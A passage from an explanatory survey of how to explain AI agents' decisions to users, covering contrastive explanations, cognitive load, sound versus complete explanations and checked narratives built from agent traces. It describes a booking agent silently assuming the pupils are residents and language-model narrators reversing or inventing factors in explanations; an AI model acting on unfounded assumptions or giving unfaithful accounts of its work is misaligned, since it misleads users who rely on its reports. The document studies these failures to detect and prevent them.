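*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) applies the idea of a foil to agents whose programmers write out their goals and options. These *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) agents have information about their situation (beliefs), goals (desires) and plans they have committed to (intentions). The programmer can represent a goal and the ways to achieve it as a tree. At some points in the tree the agent must carry out all of the steps below, and at others it picks one of several alternatives.

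In Winikoff's example, an agent has to get coffee. The coffee in the kitchen is free but poor, and requires a staff card, which can be the agent's own or a colleague's. A colleague called Ann has better coffee in her office, but she has to be there. The shop sells good coffee at a high price. The agent fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. If someone asks why it fetched its own card, a full explanation contains six factors:

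- It had the goal of getting kitchen coffee.
- Its own card was available.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It prefers using its own card to using a colleague's.
- It prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If the user asks why the agent fetched its own card *instead of a colleague's*, the explanation includes only that its own card was available and that it prefers using its own. Winikoff's algorithm finds the point in the tree where the two actions diverge and removes the goals, conditions and preferences above it. It removes Ann's absence because that explains only why the agent went to the kitchen, where it would have gone with either card.

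Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees to measure how much shorter contrastive explanations are than full ones. Once a full explanation had more than about ten factors, the typical length of the contrastive version stayed roughly the same however long the full one became.

He also asked people about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three situations for each. After he removed unreliable responses, 104 participants remained, who had seen full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. On a five-point scale, median trust in the robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones (p = 0.009). For the drone, the figures were 3.67 and 3.17 (p = 0.042). People who saw contrastive explanations rated their own understanding higher in only one of the six situations (p = 0.041), which is weak evidence after six comparisons. Winikoff didn't test their actual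 understanding.

Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two situations, people who saw the full explanation were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who saw none. So the study is better evidence that long explanations can put people off than that contrastive ones help. Since both systems deserved trust, the study also can't show whether contrastive explanations would help people notice a bad decision.

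When participants compared contrastive and full explanations directly, they preferred the contrastive one in two situations and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two. Winikoff suggests that some of the contrastive explanations had the wrong foil. One explained why the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, so it didn't mention that the pancake was ready to flip, which was relevant to anyone wondering why the robot flipped it at that point.

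These explanations are faithful because the software derives them from the same tree that determines what the agent does. An agent that runs on a language model doesn't normally have such a tree, so a designer would have to reconstruct the alternatives from the log, as with the two child prices at the aquarium, or make the agent choose from a written list of options.

### When nobody knows what the user expects

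The main objection to all these methods is that someone has to guess what the user believes. A wrong guess can produce an explanation that is true and short but answers a question she didn't have.

The obvious remedy is to ask the user what she expects. Winikoff recommends letting users name the foil themselves. Sreedharan and colleagues describe *conditional explanations*, in which the agent asks questions and explains only what the answers show to be necessary. For example, a robot asks its commander whether she knows that a certain path has collapsed. If she does, its route already makes sense to her and needs no explanation. But a question can also give away information. A teacher who is asked "Did you know that groups may split?" learns fact b, and fact a is then no longer enough. Asking "What time were you expecting?" doesn't have this problem. Sreedharan and colleagues also admit that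 asking questions to find out how little the agent can say could count as lying by omission.

Users' questions also reveal what they believe. A teacher who asks "Why not 9:30?" has named her foil and probably doesn't know that the slot is full. If she then asks "Why not two groups at 9:30?", she evidently knows that groups may split but may not know about the fee. The agent then only has to show that its plan is better than the alternatives she has mentioned. *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2022) cites several systems that refine their model of a person from answers, criticisms and requests for explanation.

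If she asks only "Why 10:30?", the software can use a typical case for comparison. Miller suggests that a program that assesses glaucoma risk could compare a patient who has the disease with typical people who don't. For the teacher, the typical case might be the time of the school's last visit. This is still a guess at what she expected, so the answer should state the comparison ("You entered at 9:30 last year, but...") to let her correct it.

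A third option is to give one explanation that works for every user the agent considers possible, which Sreedharan and colleagues call a *conformant explanation*. If the agent is unsure about *k* of the user's beliefs, there are 2^*k* possible users. In one of their examples, a robot is unsure about four of its commander's beliefs, so there are 16 possible commanders. A three-part explanation works for all of them, but one part is something the actual commander already knew.

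The agent can cover all 16 cases by testing the corrected model twice, once with the uncertain beliefs that make the goal easiest to reach and once with those that make it hardest. If its plan is the best one in the easiest case and still works in the hardest, it must be the best in every case between them.

An explanation can also cover most of the possible users rather than all. Its *robustness* is the total probability of the user models for which it works. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the teacher already knows that groups may split, and that she knows neither of the other facts. Fact a alone then has a robustness of 0.7, while a and c together have a robustness of 1. Adding the fee takes only half a sentence, so it is hardly worth asking her a question to find out whether she needs it. When the system is unsure about many of her beliefs, a question may save her a lot of reading.

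But none of these remedies would have saved the teacher the 300-dollar surcharge. Model reconciliation corrects the user's beliefs to match the agent's, and in that case the teacher knew where her pupils lived and the agent didn't. Zahedi and colleagues also discuss systems in which the person corrects the agent, but the teacher had no reason to do that because the booking already looked right to her. For the same reason, the smallest set of corrections was empty. She couldn't name a foil either, because she didn't know there was a second child price, so the contrast between the two prices had to come from the log.

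## How much detail can be left out?

The sentence about residency draws on five of the log's twelve lines, and the teacher loses nothing by skipping the other seven. Leaving out the second child price would shorten it further, but she could again believe the wrong total of 750 dollars. To decide what to cut, a designer needs to know how much readers can take in and what they would get wrong without each detail.

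### What a reader can hold in mind

*The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2001) argues from a wide range of experiments that people can hold only three to five *chunks* in mind at once. A chunk is a group of items that a person remembers as a single unit. The better-known limit of seven comes from a 1956 article by the psychologist George Miller, but according to Cowan it was only a rough estimate and a rhetorical device.

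To check the 750 dollars against the log, the teacher has to keep track of two child prices, the number of children and where they live. That is four chunks before she looks at the adults or the day. A colleague who books the same trip every year might remember both prices as one chunk, "the resident discount", and have more room for the other details. The same text can therefore overload one reader and suit another.

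An explanation can contain more than four facts even with a limit of four chunks, because a reader can look back at the screen. The right size for an explanation is still an open question. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026), which discusses models that explain decisions about tabular data by showing typical cases, calls for experiments on how explanation size affects people's performance and response time.

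Educational psychologists distinguish three kinds of *cognitive load*, the mental effort a task takes. *Intrinsic load* comes from the subject and grows with the number of pieces a person has to relate to one another. *Extraneous load* comes from the subject's presentation. *Germane load* is the effort of building an understanding. For the teacher, relating the price to residency is intrinsic load, and searching the log for the two child prices is extraneous. If she stops to wonder what other details the agent fills in when she doesn't specify them, that effort is germane, and an explanation that spared her that effort would be easier to read but less useful.

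Cutting words can make a text harder to process. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) tracked people's eyes as they read news articles with labels disclosing the use of AI. One-line labels led to longer fixations and more eye movements, while detailed labels did not. Interviews suggest that the short labels left readers wondering what exactly the AI had done. The effect was limited to attention, since pupil size and readers' ratings of their own effort did not differ between the labels.

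Adding a second explanation can also slow people down by more than the time it takes to read. In the tank game, Anderson and colleagues measured how much longer people took over each decision when they had saliency maps or reward bars. On every decision, the delay for people who had both was longer than the two separate delays added together. These people also had to work out how the explanations fitted together, which is extra intrinsic load.

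### The truth and the whole truth

A designer can simplify an explanation by leaving out parts of the process or describing a simpler process than the real one. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) tested the two separately. It calls an explanation *sound* if each part truthfully describes the system ("nothing but the truth"), which is close to faithfulness, and *complete* if it describes the whole system ("the whole truth"). For example, "The agent worked out where your pupils live and chose the matching ticket" covers the important choice but is unsound, because the agent didn't choose that way.

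The researchers built a two-stage music recommender. It first searched the records of about 200,000 listeners for the 15 whose tastes were most like the participant's, and took artists from their collections. It then chose songs using 100 *decision trees*, each of which checks a series of features, such as a song's loudness or tempo, and votes for or against the song. Seventeen people without a background in computer science listened to up to eight recommendations and received explanations on paper. After each song, they said why they thought the system had chosen it.

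| Group | Explanation of the song | Explanation of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | A sample of the real trees | All 15 similar listeners, the system's confidence, an overview of the process |
| Medium on both | One tree trained to imitate the 100 | 10 listeners, confidence |
| Sound but incomplete | A sample of the real trees | 5 listeners |
| Complete but unsound | A single feature, such as danceability | All 15 listeners, confidence, an overview of the process |

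All four groups also received a full list of the features the system could use. Kulesza and colleagues subtracted each person's incorrect statements about the system from the correct ones and converted the result to a score from 0 to 10.

People with the fullest explanation got three of the four highest scores, while most of the medium group scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the fullest explanation to overwhelm people and the medium one to work best. The group with sound but incomplete explanations also did badly. People who saw the real trees spent much of their attention on them. They looked at the overview about half as often as people who saw a single feature, and expressed uncertainty or asked for more information about twice as often as the other participants.

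The group with complete but unsound explanations had the second-highest average score and the best understanding of how the system chose artists, but trusted the explanations least. One participant, whose sheets kept citing loudness, said, "I'm really not understanding why it keeps going back to that".

Kulesza and colleagues argue against oversimplifying explanations. Many commercial recommenders give a one-sentence reason, which may tell users too little to correct the system. Users who sense that it is not the real reason may also stop reading explanations. The researchers recommend explanations that are both sound and complete where users will tolerate them. Otherwise, they recommend giving up some soundness before completeness.

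The experiment had only four or five people in each group, so it suggests this order of priorities but doesn't establish it. It also had no group whose explanations were both unsound and incomplete, though the researchers' criticism of one-sentence reasons is largely about such explanations. And the advice to give up soundness first suits recommending music better than making bookings. Someone given a false reason for a song loses a few minutes. But a teacher who is falsely told that the agent worked out where her pupils live will stop checking that herself, even though it was the one thing she needed to check.

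Even with a complete list of the features the recommender used, every participant at some point assumed that it also used information it didn't have, such as the tone of the singer's voice. One had read the list several times before she asked whether the computer considered the lyrics. An explanation may therefore have to state what information the system lacked. The teacher, for example, pictured the agent as an assistant who would have asked where the pupils live. Saying "The agent has no information about where your pupils live" would have corrected this assumption.

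### Which cases a short description merges

An abstraction gives several different cases the same description, so the harm it can do depends on how differently those cases turn out. If two runs of an agent have the same description, a reader who has only that description must expect the same of both. This is harmless if the runs differ only in whether the agent closed a cookie banner, but not if only one of them ends in a surcharge.

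The loss can be measured in dollars. If *b*(*x*) is the final bill for run *x*, and *e*(*f*(*x*)) is the bill a reader expects from the description, then the average loss over *N* runs is

loss(*f*) = (1/*N*) × Σ |*e*(*f*(*x*)) − *b*(*x*)|.

Suppose the agent has made 100 bookings for groups the size of the teacher's, 20 of them for weekends. Eight groups came from outside the state but hadn't said so, and each paid a $300 surcharge. In two weekday bookings, the cheapest ticket sold out while the agent was filling in the form, which added $6 to the bill. All readers know which day they chose and where their pupils live.

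| Description | Wrong predictions | Total error in dollars |
|---|---:|---:|
| "It buys the cheapest ticket." | 10 | 8 × 300 + 2 × 6 = 2,412 |
| "The tickets cost 750 dollars for residents and 1,050 for non-residents." | 22 | 20 × 56 + 2 × 6 = 1,132 |
| "It buys the cheapest ticket, and it assumes residents unless told otherwise." | 2 | 2 × 6 = 12 |

A teacher who reads the first description expects to pay the lowest price on the website. In the eight bookings with a surcharge, the agent bought the cheapest ticket, so the description is true, but she still predicts the wrong bill. Adding the clause about residents lets a teacher from outside the state look up the other price before she pays, which removes all eight errors.

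This clause raises the share of correct predictions only from 90 to 98 percent, but it removes 99.5 percent of the error measured in dollars. Counting correct predictions can even rank the descriptions in the wrong order. The description that lists two prices ignores the weekend supplement, so it is wrong more than twice as often as "It buys the cheapest ticket", but its errors add up to less than half as much in dollars.

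The calculation depends on who will read the description. If every school that uses the agent is in the state, the clause about residents doesn't help them and takes up space that could go to the weekend price. The calculation also depends on which runs the designer has seen. A mistake that happens once in 1,000 bookings will be missing from a sample of 100 about 90 percent of the time, so the designer also has to ask what could go wrong and how much harm it would do.

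Some behaviour has no short description that is also accurate. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that learned to play the arcade game Amidar. The agent seemed to dodge enemies skilfully, and the researchers wanted their software to produce explanations such as "It went west to avoid the enemy", but it never produced sensible ones. When they removed enemies or marked parts of the board as already visited, the agent's score fell sharply. The agent had memorized good moves for familiar situations and had no general rule about enemies.

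The description "It avoids enemies" would have fit most ordinary games well. A designer who tests a description only against the runs that suggested it can't tell whether the agent follows that rule or the pattern just happens to fit. Before telling users that the booking agent "buys the cheapest ticket," the designer therefore needs to test that description on forms with unfamiliar layouts.

### Putting it in the user's words

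A description can leave out the right details and still use terms that mean nothing to the reader. Druce and colleagues give the example of a computer vision system that fails to detect a pedestrian. A useful explanation might be that the system would have detected the person in brighter clothing, but its input is pixels, with no variable for clothing. Researchers can change some pixels and observe the effect, but treating the result as a fact about clothing can lead to false conclusions.

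Their solution was to train a second model that predicts the AI's actions from concepts people use. For the pedestrian, these might be height, clothing colour and position. They applied the method to an AI that helped people defend a base in the strategy game StarCraft II. The explanations mentioned things like the soldiers' health and the number of enemies in the top half of the map. Participants understood the AI better and played better with its help after seeing the explanations. They were compared with how they played before any explanation, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the vocabulary.

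The aquarium log needs less translation. "Child ticket = resident" becomes "The agent priced your pupils as state residents." But a translation also leaves out detail and can group cases that the agent treats differently, so the cases to check are those near the boundary. "The agent used the local price" sounds friendlier, but a teacher whose school is ten minutes away across the state line would probably think the local price covered her pupils.

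The reader's job and expertise determine how technical the description should be. A developer who has to fix the agent, for example, needs to know which field it set and what the form offered. The reader's question also sets a minimum level of detail. If the teacher asks why the agent didn't choose the 18-dollar ticket, the answer has to be detailed enough to distinguish that ticket from the one the agent bought.

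Designers can also choose between words and pictures. In *What kind of technology transparency do users appreciate?*, Hein, Ullrich and colleagues (2025) showed 293 people mock-ups of a weather app and a sleep tracker. In the weather scenario, participants decided whether a friend's lemon tree could stay on the balcony overnight. One group saw only the forecast. Another also saw a two-sentence explanation that included how far the real temperature might differ from the forecast, and a third saw a graph with a band of possible temperatures. For the sleep tracker, the explanations covered the data behind a recommendation to get up earlier.

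Participants then chose the best of four descriptions of how each app works. Those who had read the text did better than those who had seen the graphs (p = 0.008) and those who had no explanation (p < 0.001). The graphs gave no significant advantage over no explanation (p = 0.073). Participants were also 0.84 points more satisfied with the text on a seven-point scale, although Hein and colleagues had expected them to prefer the graphs.

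Neither kind of explanation significantly improved how well people felt they understood the apps, compared with no explanation. How well people thought they understood the apps was also only weakly correlated with what they got right (0.13).

The result is weaker evidence against graphs in general. Most participants were students who imagined using the apps, and the weather graph may have been hard to read. It fell further behind text in satisfaction and felt understanding than the sleep graphs did, which used smileys to help people interpret them. The test may also have favoured the text, since people could match its wording to the answers. Hein and colleagues suggest testing text and graphs together, since earlier studies indicate that a combination may work better than either alone.

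### Showing the rest on request

With *progressive disclosure*, the interface first shows a short explanation and gives more detail when the user asks for it, so the designer doesn't have to choose one level of detail for everybody. Meske and colleagues recommend this for people who are tired or short of time. They observed that users "often skip long texts and only read the first sentence", and some users said they preferred guidance to seeing everything at once.

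*Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of design guidelines from the business software company SAP, defines four levels of explanation. Level 0 has no explanation. Level 1 is a label or icon that marks an AI output, sometimes with a hint such as "Ranked By: Price, Delivery Time". Level 2 gives the main reasons in at most three short sentences and normally limits a breakdown to three to five factors, which happens to match Cowan's range. Level 3 is a full report with supporting data and information for audits. Each level should add something new, so if the label already lists the factors, the next level should show which mattered most.

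Much of the argument for starting simple comes from experiments with the E-meter, an app that Springer and Whittaker (2018, *Progressive Disclosure*) built to judge how positive or negative a piece of writing is. It adds up scores for individual words, using the 600 that best predicted people's moods in an earlier project. One version showed only a gauge for the whole text. The other also coloured each word to show how the system had interpreted it.

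One hundred people used both versions, which ran the same algorithm. They expected the version with coloured words to be more accurate, but no longer thought so after trying it. Their comments suggest that the colours distracted them and undermined the simple ideas they had formed about how the system worked. The colours also exposed mistakes. For example, a system that scores words separately would count the "happy" in "not happy" as positive, and a user who saw the word turn green would know that something was wrong.

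In a later article with four studies, Springer and Whittaker found that people consulted the detailed feedback more, and learned more from it, while they were still working out how the system operated. But when the detail revealed errors, it could make the system seem less accurate. The researchers suggest that users may benefit from simple initial feedback that hides potential errors, so they can form a working idea of the system before seeing its faults.

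This advice is based partly on how accurate people thought the system was, and their lower opinion may have been justified. The E-meter was off by about 16 points on average on its 100-point scale. Hiding the errors would have made people think better of it without making it more accurate. A user can compare a mood gauge's result with her own feelings and loses little if it is wrong. The teacher can't check the price that way, and a first layer that hid potential errors would hide line 8.

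Progressive disclosure also doesn't reliably reduce the effort an explanation takes. Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, gave 32 people either summaries or detailed accounts of an AI system's training data, with and without progressive disclosure. The detailed accounts took more effort, but participants preferred them and felt they understood the system better. Revealing the information on request did not effectively reduce the effort, though people felt they had learned more.

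The same researchers warn against taking these preferences at face value. *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (2026) reports that participants read some parts of the detailed accounts and overlooked others, so a long explanation can leave people more confident but with an incomplete understanding. The summaries sometimes made people uncertain, which Anik and Bunt treat as a risk because readers may have too little information to judge the system. But someone who has read only a summary has good reason to be unsure.

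People also don't always open the layer that would help them most. In the music experiment, participants consulted the sheet about the current song for almost every recommendation and rarely returned to the overview of the process. Yet half of those who did refer to the overview described the process correctly, a higher share than for any other sheet. Participants may have looked at the song sheet more often partly because it was the only one that changed.

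A link labelled "Details" works for a user who suspects that something is missing, but the teacher suspected nothing. The first layer therefore has to include the fact that the price depends on residency, even if the designer has to drop something else to make room. The wording of the aquarium's residency rule can go behind a link, because a teacher who has read the first sentence knows whether she needs it. SAP advises companies not to give most business users a link to the most detailed level, except in high-risk or unusual cases. A company that follows this advice has to treat a disputed bill as one of those exceptions.

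## How are the chosen signals put together into one account?

Suppose the first layer of an explanation lists the right facts for the teacher: resident child price 12, non-resident child price 18, resident ticket selected, weekday selected, total 750. She can spot the surcharge from these, but she has to work out for herself that the choice of ticket produced the total. An account makes that connection for her by putting events in order, linking causes to effects, relating both to what she asked for, and stating the outcome.

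### What holds an account together

According to the *event-indexing model* in psychology, readers connect each event in a text to earlier ones by time, place, the people and things involved, cause, and goal. *Situation models, mental simulations, and abstract concepts in discourse comprehension* explains that an event should be easier to process the more of these it shares with what readers already have in mind. The screenshot in line 11 of the aquarium log comes straight after the total, but it would interrupt an account of what the tickets cost because it doesn't serve the teacher's goal.

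Causal links also affect what readers remember. Parra and Radvansky (2026), in *Different kinds of causality in event cognition*, reanalysed three earlier studies of people's memory for short stories and novels. They counted two events as causally linked if the earlier one was still operating when the later one occurred, and was at least partly necessary and sufficient to bring it about. People remembered an event better when it led to more later events, while the number of earlier events that led to it mattered much less. This is a reason to state what a choice led to, as in "The agent chose the resident ticket, which brought the total to 750 dollars", though remembering a story isn't the same as understanding a system.

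The same criteria help to decide where an account can use "so" or "because". The resident child ticket caused the subtotal of 600 dollars, because it was still selected when the form calculated the subtotal, and the non-resident child ticket would have produced 900. The agent's line about the children's ages explains why it chose a child ticket, but not why it chose the resident one. "The children are 7 to 9, so the agent chose the resident child ticket" therefore gives a false reason for the choice that cost the teacher money. The log contains no reason for that choice, and an honest account has to say so.

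Software can store these links explicitly. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) represents a run as a graph whose nodes are steps and pieces of evidence, with labelled connections recording how they relate. A program that writes from such a graph can reserve "because" for connections labelled as causal.

### Templates, rationales and narrated scores

The simplest automatic method is a *template*, a sentence with gaps for the software to fill, such as "The agent chose the ___ ticket at ___ dollars." Templates are easy to control, but *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (Cedro and Martens, 2026) notes that the text often sounds rigid and unnatural.

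Other researchers trained software on people's explanations of their own actions. *Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2017) treated the task as translating a game-playing agent's situation and action into English. For a later version, described in *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues recorded 60 people playing Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. The game paused after each move so the player could explain it aloud. The researchers trained a neural network on more than 2,000 of these explanations to produce a *rationale* for any move, such as "I move to the left so I can jump onto the next log."

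One version of the network received only the squares around the frog, which are enough for an agent to learn the game. Another received the whole board. When 65 people compared the two versions' rationales, 48 said the whole-board rationales gave them more confidence in the agent, and 15 chose the other version's. Participants liked the impression that the agent was planning ahead. But an agent that sees only the nearby squares can't have considered a truck on the far side of the board, even if the rationale sounds sensible.

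Ehsan and colleagues define a rationale as a justification that follows how a human would think, and say that it need not reveal how the agent decided. Their studies measured only ratings and preferences. Participants watched moves made by human players, so there was no agent's decision for the rationales to match.

Language models made fluent text much easier to produce, so researchers began using them to put feature attributions into words. Cedro and Martens distinguish a *description*, which lists the scores, from a *narrative*, which connects them. In their example, a model predicts that a 22-year-old who wants to borrow 3,632 euros is a good credit risk. The loan amount has a SHAP score of +0.13, towards bad risk, and the applicant's age has a score of −0.12, towards good risk. In the narrative, the model "starts by looking at" the amount, age then shifts the assessment back towards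 good risk, and smaller factors add to that effect.

The narrative is easier to follow, but it adds a sequence that isn't in the scores. SHAP scores are averages over every order, so they can't show that the model started with the loan amount. The narrative also puts the direction of the score for age into words without explaining why being 22 should make someone a better risk.

Cedro and Martens propose seven measures of how narrative a text is. One of them uses *perplexity*, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict:

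continuity = (perplexity with sentences shuffled − perplexity in order) / perplexity in order

Shuffling raises the perplexity of the credit narrative from 15.10 to 22.89, a continuity of 0.52. The description's perplexity rises from 4.65 to 6.49, a continuity of 0.40. Another measure counts phrases such as "as a result" and "due to". These measures can distinguish a connected text from a list, but they don't test whether the connections are true. For example, the false sentence about the children's ages would score higher because it contains "so".

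### Checking the text after writing it

Language models sometimes change the facts they are supposed to narrate. *How good is my story?* (2024) describes a check in which one model writes a narrative from a table of SHAP scores and another extracts its claims, so that software can compare them with the table. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) builds this check into a loop. A language model extracts the rank, direction of effect, and value of each of the four most important features. A fixed rule compares these with the SHAP table, and the narrator revises the text if anything differs.

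He and Martens tried the loop on 100 narratives about predictions such as whether a student would pass an exam. The best version, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, reduced the number of unfaithful narratives from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after two. They had started from the worst of four batches to leave room for improvement, so the gain on typical narratives would probably be smaller.

Adding a model that commented on the text's coherence undid most of the benefit, leaving 28 unfaithful narratives in one version and 25 in another. To make the text flow better, this model sometimes suggested grouping similar features, which broke their order of importance, or reversing an effect to fit common sense.

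Narrators also did this without being prompted. In one case, the SHAP table showed that a lack of family support had *raised* a student's predicted chance of passing, but the narrator wrote that it had lowered that chance. Readers would find the false version more believable and miss a sign that the prediction model had learned something odd. Narrators can also add factors. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) points out that when developers exclude a protected attribute, such as a person's sex, from a model's training, any mention of it in the narrative comes from the narrator.

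### Building a checked report before writing

An agent's log doesn't come with a table of scores that software can check a text against. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, therefore build a reference of their own, a *structured report*, before a language model writes any prose. Their method has seven steps:

1. *Normalize the trace.* Software converts the log into a standard sequence of steps and marks each item as a user query, tool input, tool output, reflection, error or final response.
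2. *Split the goal.* The user's request becomes a list of requirements, each small enough to check separately.
3. *Record what the agent treats as settled.* For each requirement at each step, a language model looks at the agent's next action. If that action shows that the agent regards the requirement as resolved, the model marks it as satisfied.
4. *Record the evidence.* The language model also looks for *internal evidence*, such as the agent's reflections and tool inputs, and *external evidence*, such as tool outputs. Every entry needs a pointer to the item in the log that supports it.
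5. *Check the pointers.* Ordinary software discards an entry if its pointer leads to something that isn't in the log or is the wrong kind of item. An optional further check tests whether the cited passage really establishes the requirement.
6. *Assign a label.* A fixed rule compares what the agent treats as settled with the evidence.
7. *Write the account.* A language model receives only the finished report. It writes an explanation of each step and a short overall summary, and it may refer only to items in the report.

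For requirement *r* at step *t*, the rule in step 6 is

label = *f*(*β_t*(*r*), *ε_t*^int(*r*), *ε_t*^ext(*r*)),

where *β* records whether the agent treats the requirement as settled, and the two *ε* terms record the internal and external evidence. Each is either open or satisfied, which gives 2³ = 8 labels. The examples in the table are made up.

| Treated as settled? | Internal evidence? | External evidence? | Label | Example |
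|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded | The agent notes the adult price, which the website also lists, and uses it. |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self grounded | The agent reasons that children of 7 to 9 pay the child price and doesn't check the age limit. |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded | The agent uses the adult price from the website without comment. |
| No | No | No | Genuine gap | The agent hasn't found the adult price and keeps looking. |
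| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded | The agent picks the resident ticket without knowing where the pupils live. |
| No | Yes | No | Missed internal evidence | The agent has worked out the total but works it out again. |
| No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence | The website lists the adult price, but the agent goes on searching for it. |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed recognition | The agent has noted the adult price from the website but searches for it again. |

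The labels describe how the agent's behaviour relates to its evidence, not whether the answer is right. If the aquarium's website listed an outdated price, a booking at that price would still be labelled externally grounded.

### The report on the aquarium run

The teacher's request doesn't mention residency, so a list of requirements based only on the request would probably omit it. In their experiments, Vineis and colleagues made the whole list at the start, and that version would then have had no residency requirement to label. Their method also allows new requirements to be added during the run. A version that did so could add "Establish whether the pupils are state residents" because line 4 of the log shows two child prices.

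At line 7, that requirement is still unresolved. The agent next selects the resident ticket, so it treats the requirement as settled. But neither its reasoning nor any tool result up to that point includes where the pupils live, so the label is "ungrounded".

The label could become wrong after line 8, because the method accepts tool inputs as internal evidence and "child ticket = resident" is a tool input. If the language model cited this line as evidence that the pupils are residents, the label would change to "self grounded", which counts as a match between behaviour and evidence. The optional check in step 5 should prevent this, because selecting an option in a form doesn't establish where anyone lives.

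With the right labels in the report, the narrator could write an account like this one, in which every sentence has a source:

| Sentence | Source |
|---|---|
| "You asked what tickets would cost for 50 children and 6 adults." | The teacher's request |
| "The aquarium's website lists child tickets at 12 dollars for state residents and 18 for non-residents." | Line 4 |
| "The agent chose the resident tickets without any information about where your pupils live." | Line 8 and the label "ungrounded" |
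| "It also chose a weekday, although you hadn't given a date." | Line 7 and the label "ungrounded" |
| "With these choices, the total came to 750 dollars." | Line 10 |

If the teacher doubts a sentence, she or an administrator can look up its source. The account gives no reason for the resident ticket because the report contains none.

Because the narrator can't use outside material, it can't mention the other possible total, 1,050 dollars, which doesn't appear in the log. A designer who wants that total in the account has to have software calculate it and add it to the report first. The day and the residency are both labeled ungrounded, so the labels don't show which problem matters more, and the designer still needs the spread between the possible totals to decide which to put first.

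He and Martens check a text after a model has written it, while Vineis and colleagues check the material that goes into it. The two methods could work together. The seven steps end with the narrator, so comparing the final text with the report would catch anything the narrator had changed.

### Comparing the accounts with direct prompting

Vineis and colleagues tested their method on 548 traces of agents answering questions. The traces came from three agent designs: one that alternates between reasoning and using tools, one that plans, acts and reflects in a loop, and one from TRAIL, an existing collection of traces that mostly record the agent's reasoning. For comparison, they prompted a language model to fill in the structured report in one go and, separately, to explain the trace directly in prose.

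To measure the reports, a human annotator built a reference report by hand for each of 32 traces. The score is

fidelity = Σ *matched_t* / Σ *required_t*,

where the sums run over all the steps, *required_t* is the number of requirements in the reference at step *t*, and *matched_t* is how many of them the generated report got entirely right. The reports from the pipeline scored 0.816 on average, and those from direct prompting scored 0.061.

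That gap is partly due to strict marking. An entry counts as wrong if any field is wrong, such as a pointer to the wrong line, so a score of 0.061 doesn't mean that 94 percent of the statements were false. By the same standard, almost one in five of the pipeline's entries contained an error. It scored lowest on the TRAIL traces, at 0.644. The reference reports also used the pipeline's own categories, so the score measures how well the pipeline applied its scheme, not whether the scheme includes what users need.

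People then rated the narratives. The table gives the percentage of positive ratings for the 86 narratives that a second language model, Muse Spark 1.2, also judged.

| | Pipeline's report, then narrative | Directly prompted report, then narrative | Directly prompted narrative |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Number of narratives | 32 | 31 | 23 |
| At least partly faithful to the trace | 100% | 87% | 48% |
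| Contains the essential information | 94% | 48% | 70% |
| Clear and well organized | 94% | 87% | 57% |
| Good overall | 97% | 55% | 22% |
| Good overall, according to the model judge | 91% | 68% | 83% |

Seventy percent of the directly prompted narratives seemed to contain the essential information, but fewer than half were even partly faithful. A reader without the trace could easily mistake such a narrative for a full account.

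Vineis and colleagues also report that people rated 31 percent of the directly prompted narratives (8 of 26) as good overall. The table gives 22 percent (5 of 23) because it covers only the narratives that the model judge also scored. People rated all three of the excluded narratives as good. By either figure, the pipeline's narratives did far better.

The model judge was much more lenient, rating 83 percent of those 23 narratives as good overall, compared with 22 percent for people. Across all three methods, it missed 22 of the 33 narratives that people had rated negatively overall. But when it compared each narrative with the pipeline's report, it was stricter than the people who compared the narratives with the trace. It accepted 60 percent as faithful, while people accepted 81 percent. It caught 14 of the 16 narratives that people considered unfaithful, but the percentages imply that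 it also rejected about 20 that people had accepted. Having a specific document to check against seems to help a model judge find errors, but also to cause false alarms.

All the reports and narratives came from the same model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. This makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show how well a more capable model would explain a trace when prompted directly. Direct prompting also produced no narrative for 99 of the 548 traces, even after 20 attempts each. Some traces were too long for the free service the researchers used, which is a limit of that service rather than of direct prompting.

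### Do readers understand the agent better?

The people in this experiment rated narratives but didn't use them to predict what an agent would do next or where it would fail. The results therefore show that the pipeline's accounts match the trace, but not that they give users a better mental model. The 32 traces people examined came from only 12 questions, and none of the tasks involved buying anything or changing a user's files.

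The method also can't explain anything missing from the log. Suppose the aquarium's form had selected the resident ticket by default and the agent hadn't changed it. The teacher would still owe the 300 dollars, but the log would have no line 8, and the method might find no action showing that the agent treated residency as settled.

Researchers can test whether people understand generated accounts. *From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring, Uncertainty Triggers* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes software that produces two texts about a causal graph from one checked list of facts. One text states the relationships directly, and the other tells a story with fictional characters. One graph, for example, shows how private tutoring affects test scores directly and through sleep and anxiety. In the experiment, 240 people each read one kind of text alongside the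 graphs and answered six questions with known answers.

The story group got 91.5 percent right and the other group 87.9 percent. This difference was not statistically significant in the main planned analysis (p = 0.572), though there was a small benefit under a different statistical model (p = 0.042). The questions were also too easy to show much difference between the groups, since 77 percent of participants answered all six correctly. The clearest gain was on questions about which variables to hold constant when measuring a total effect.

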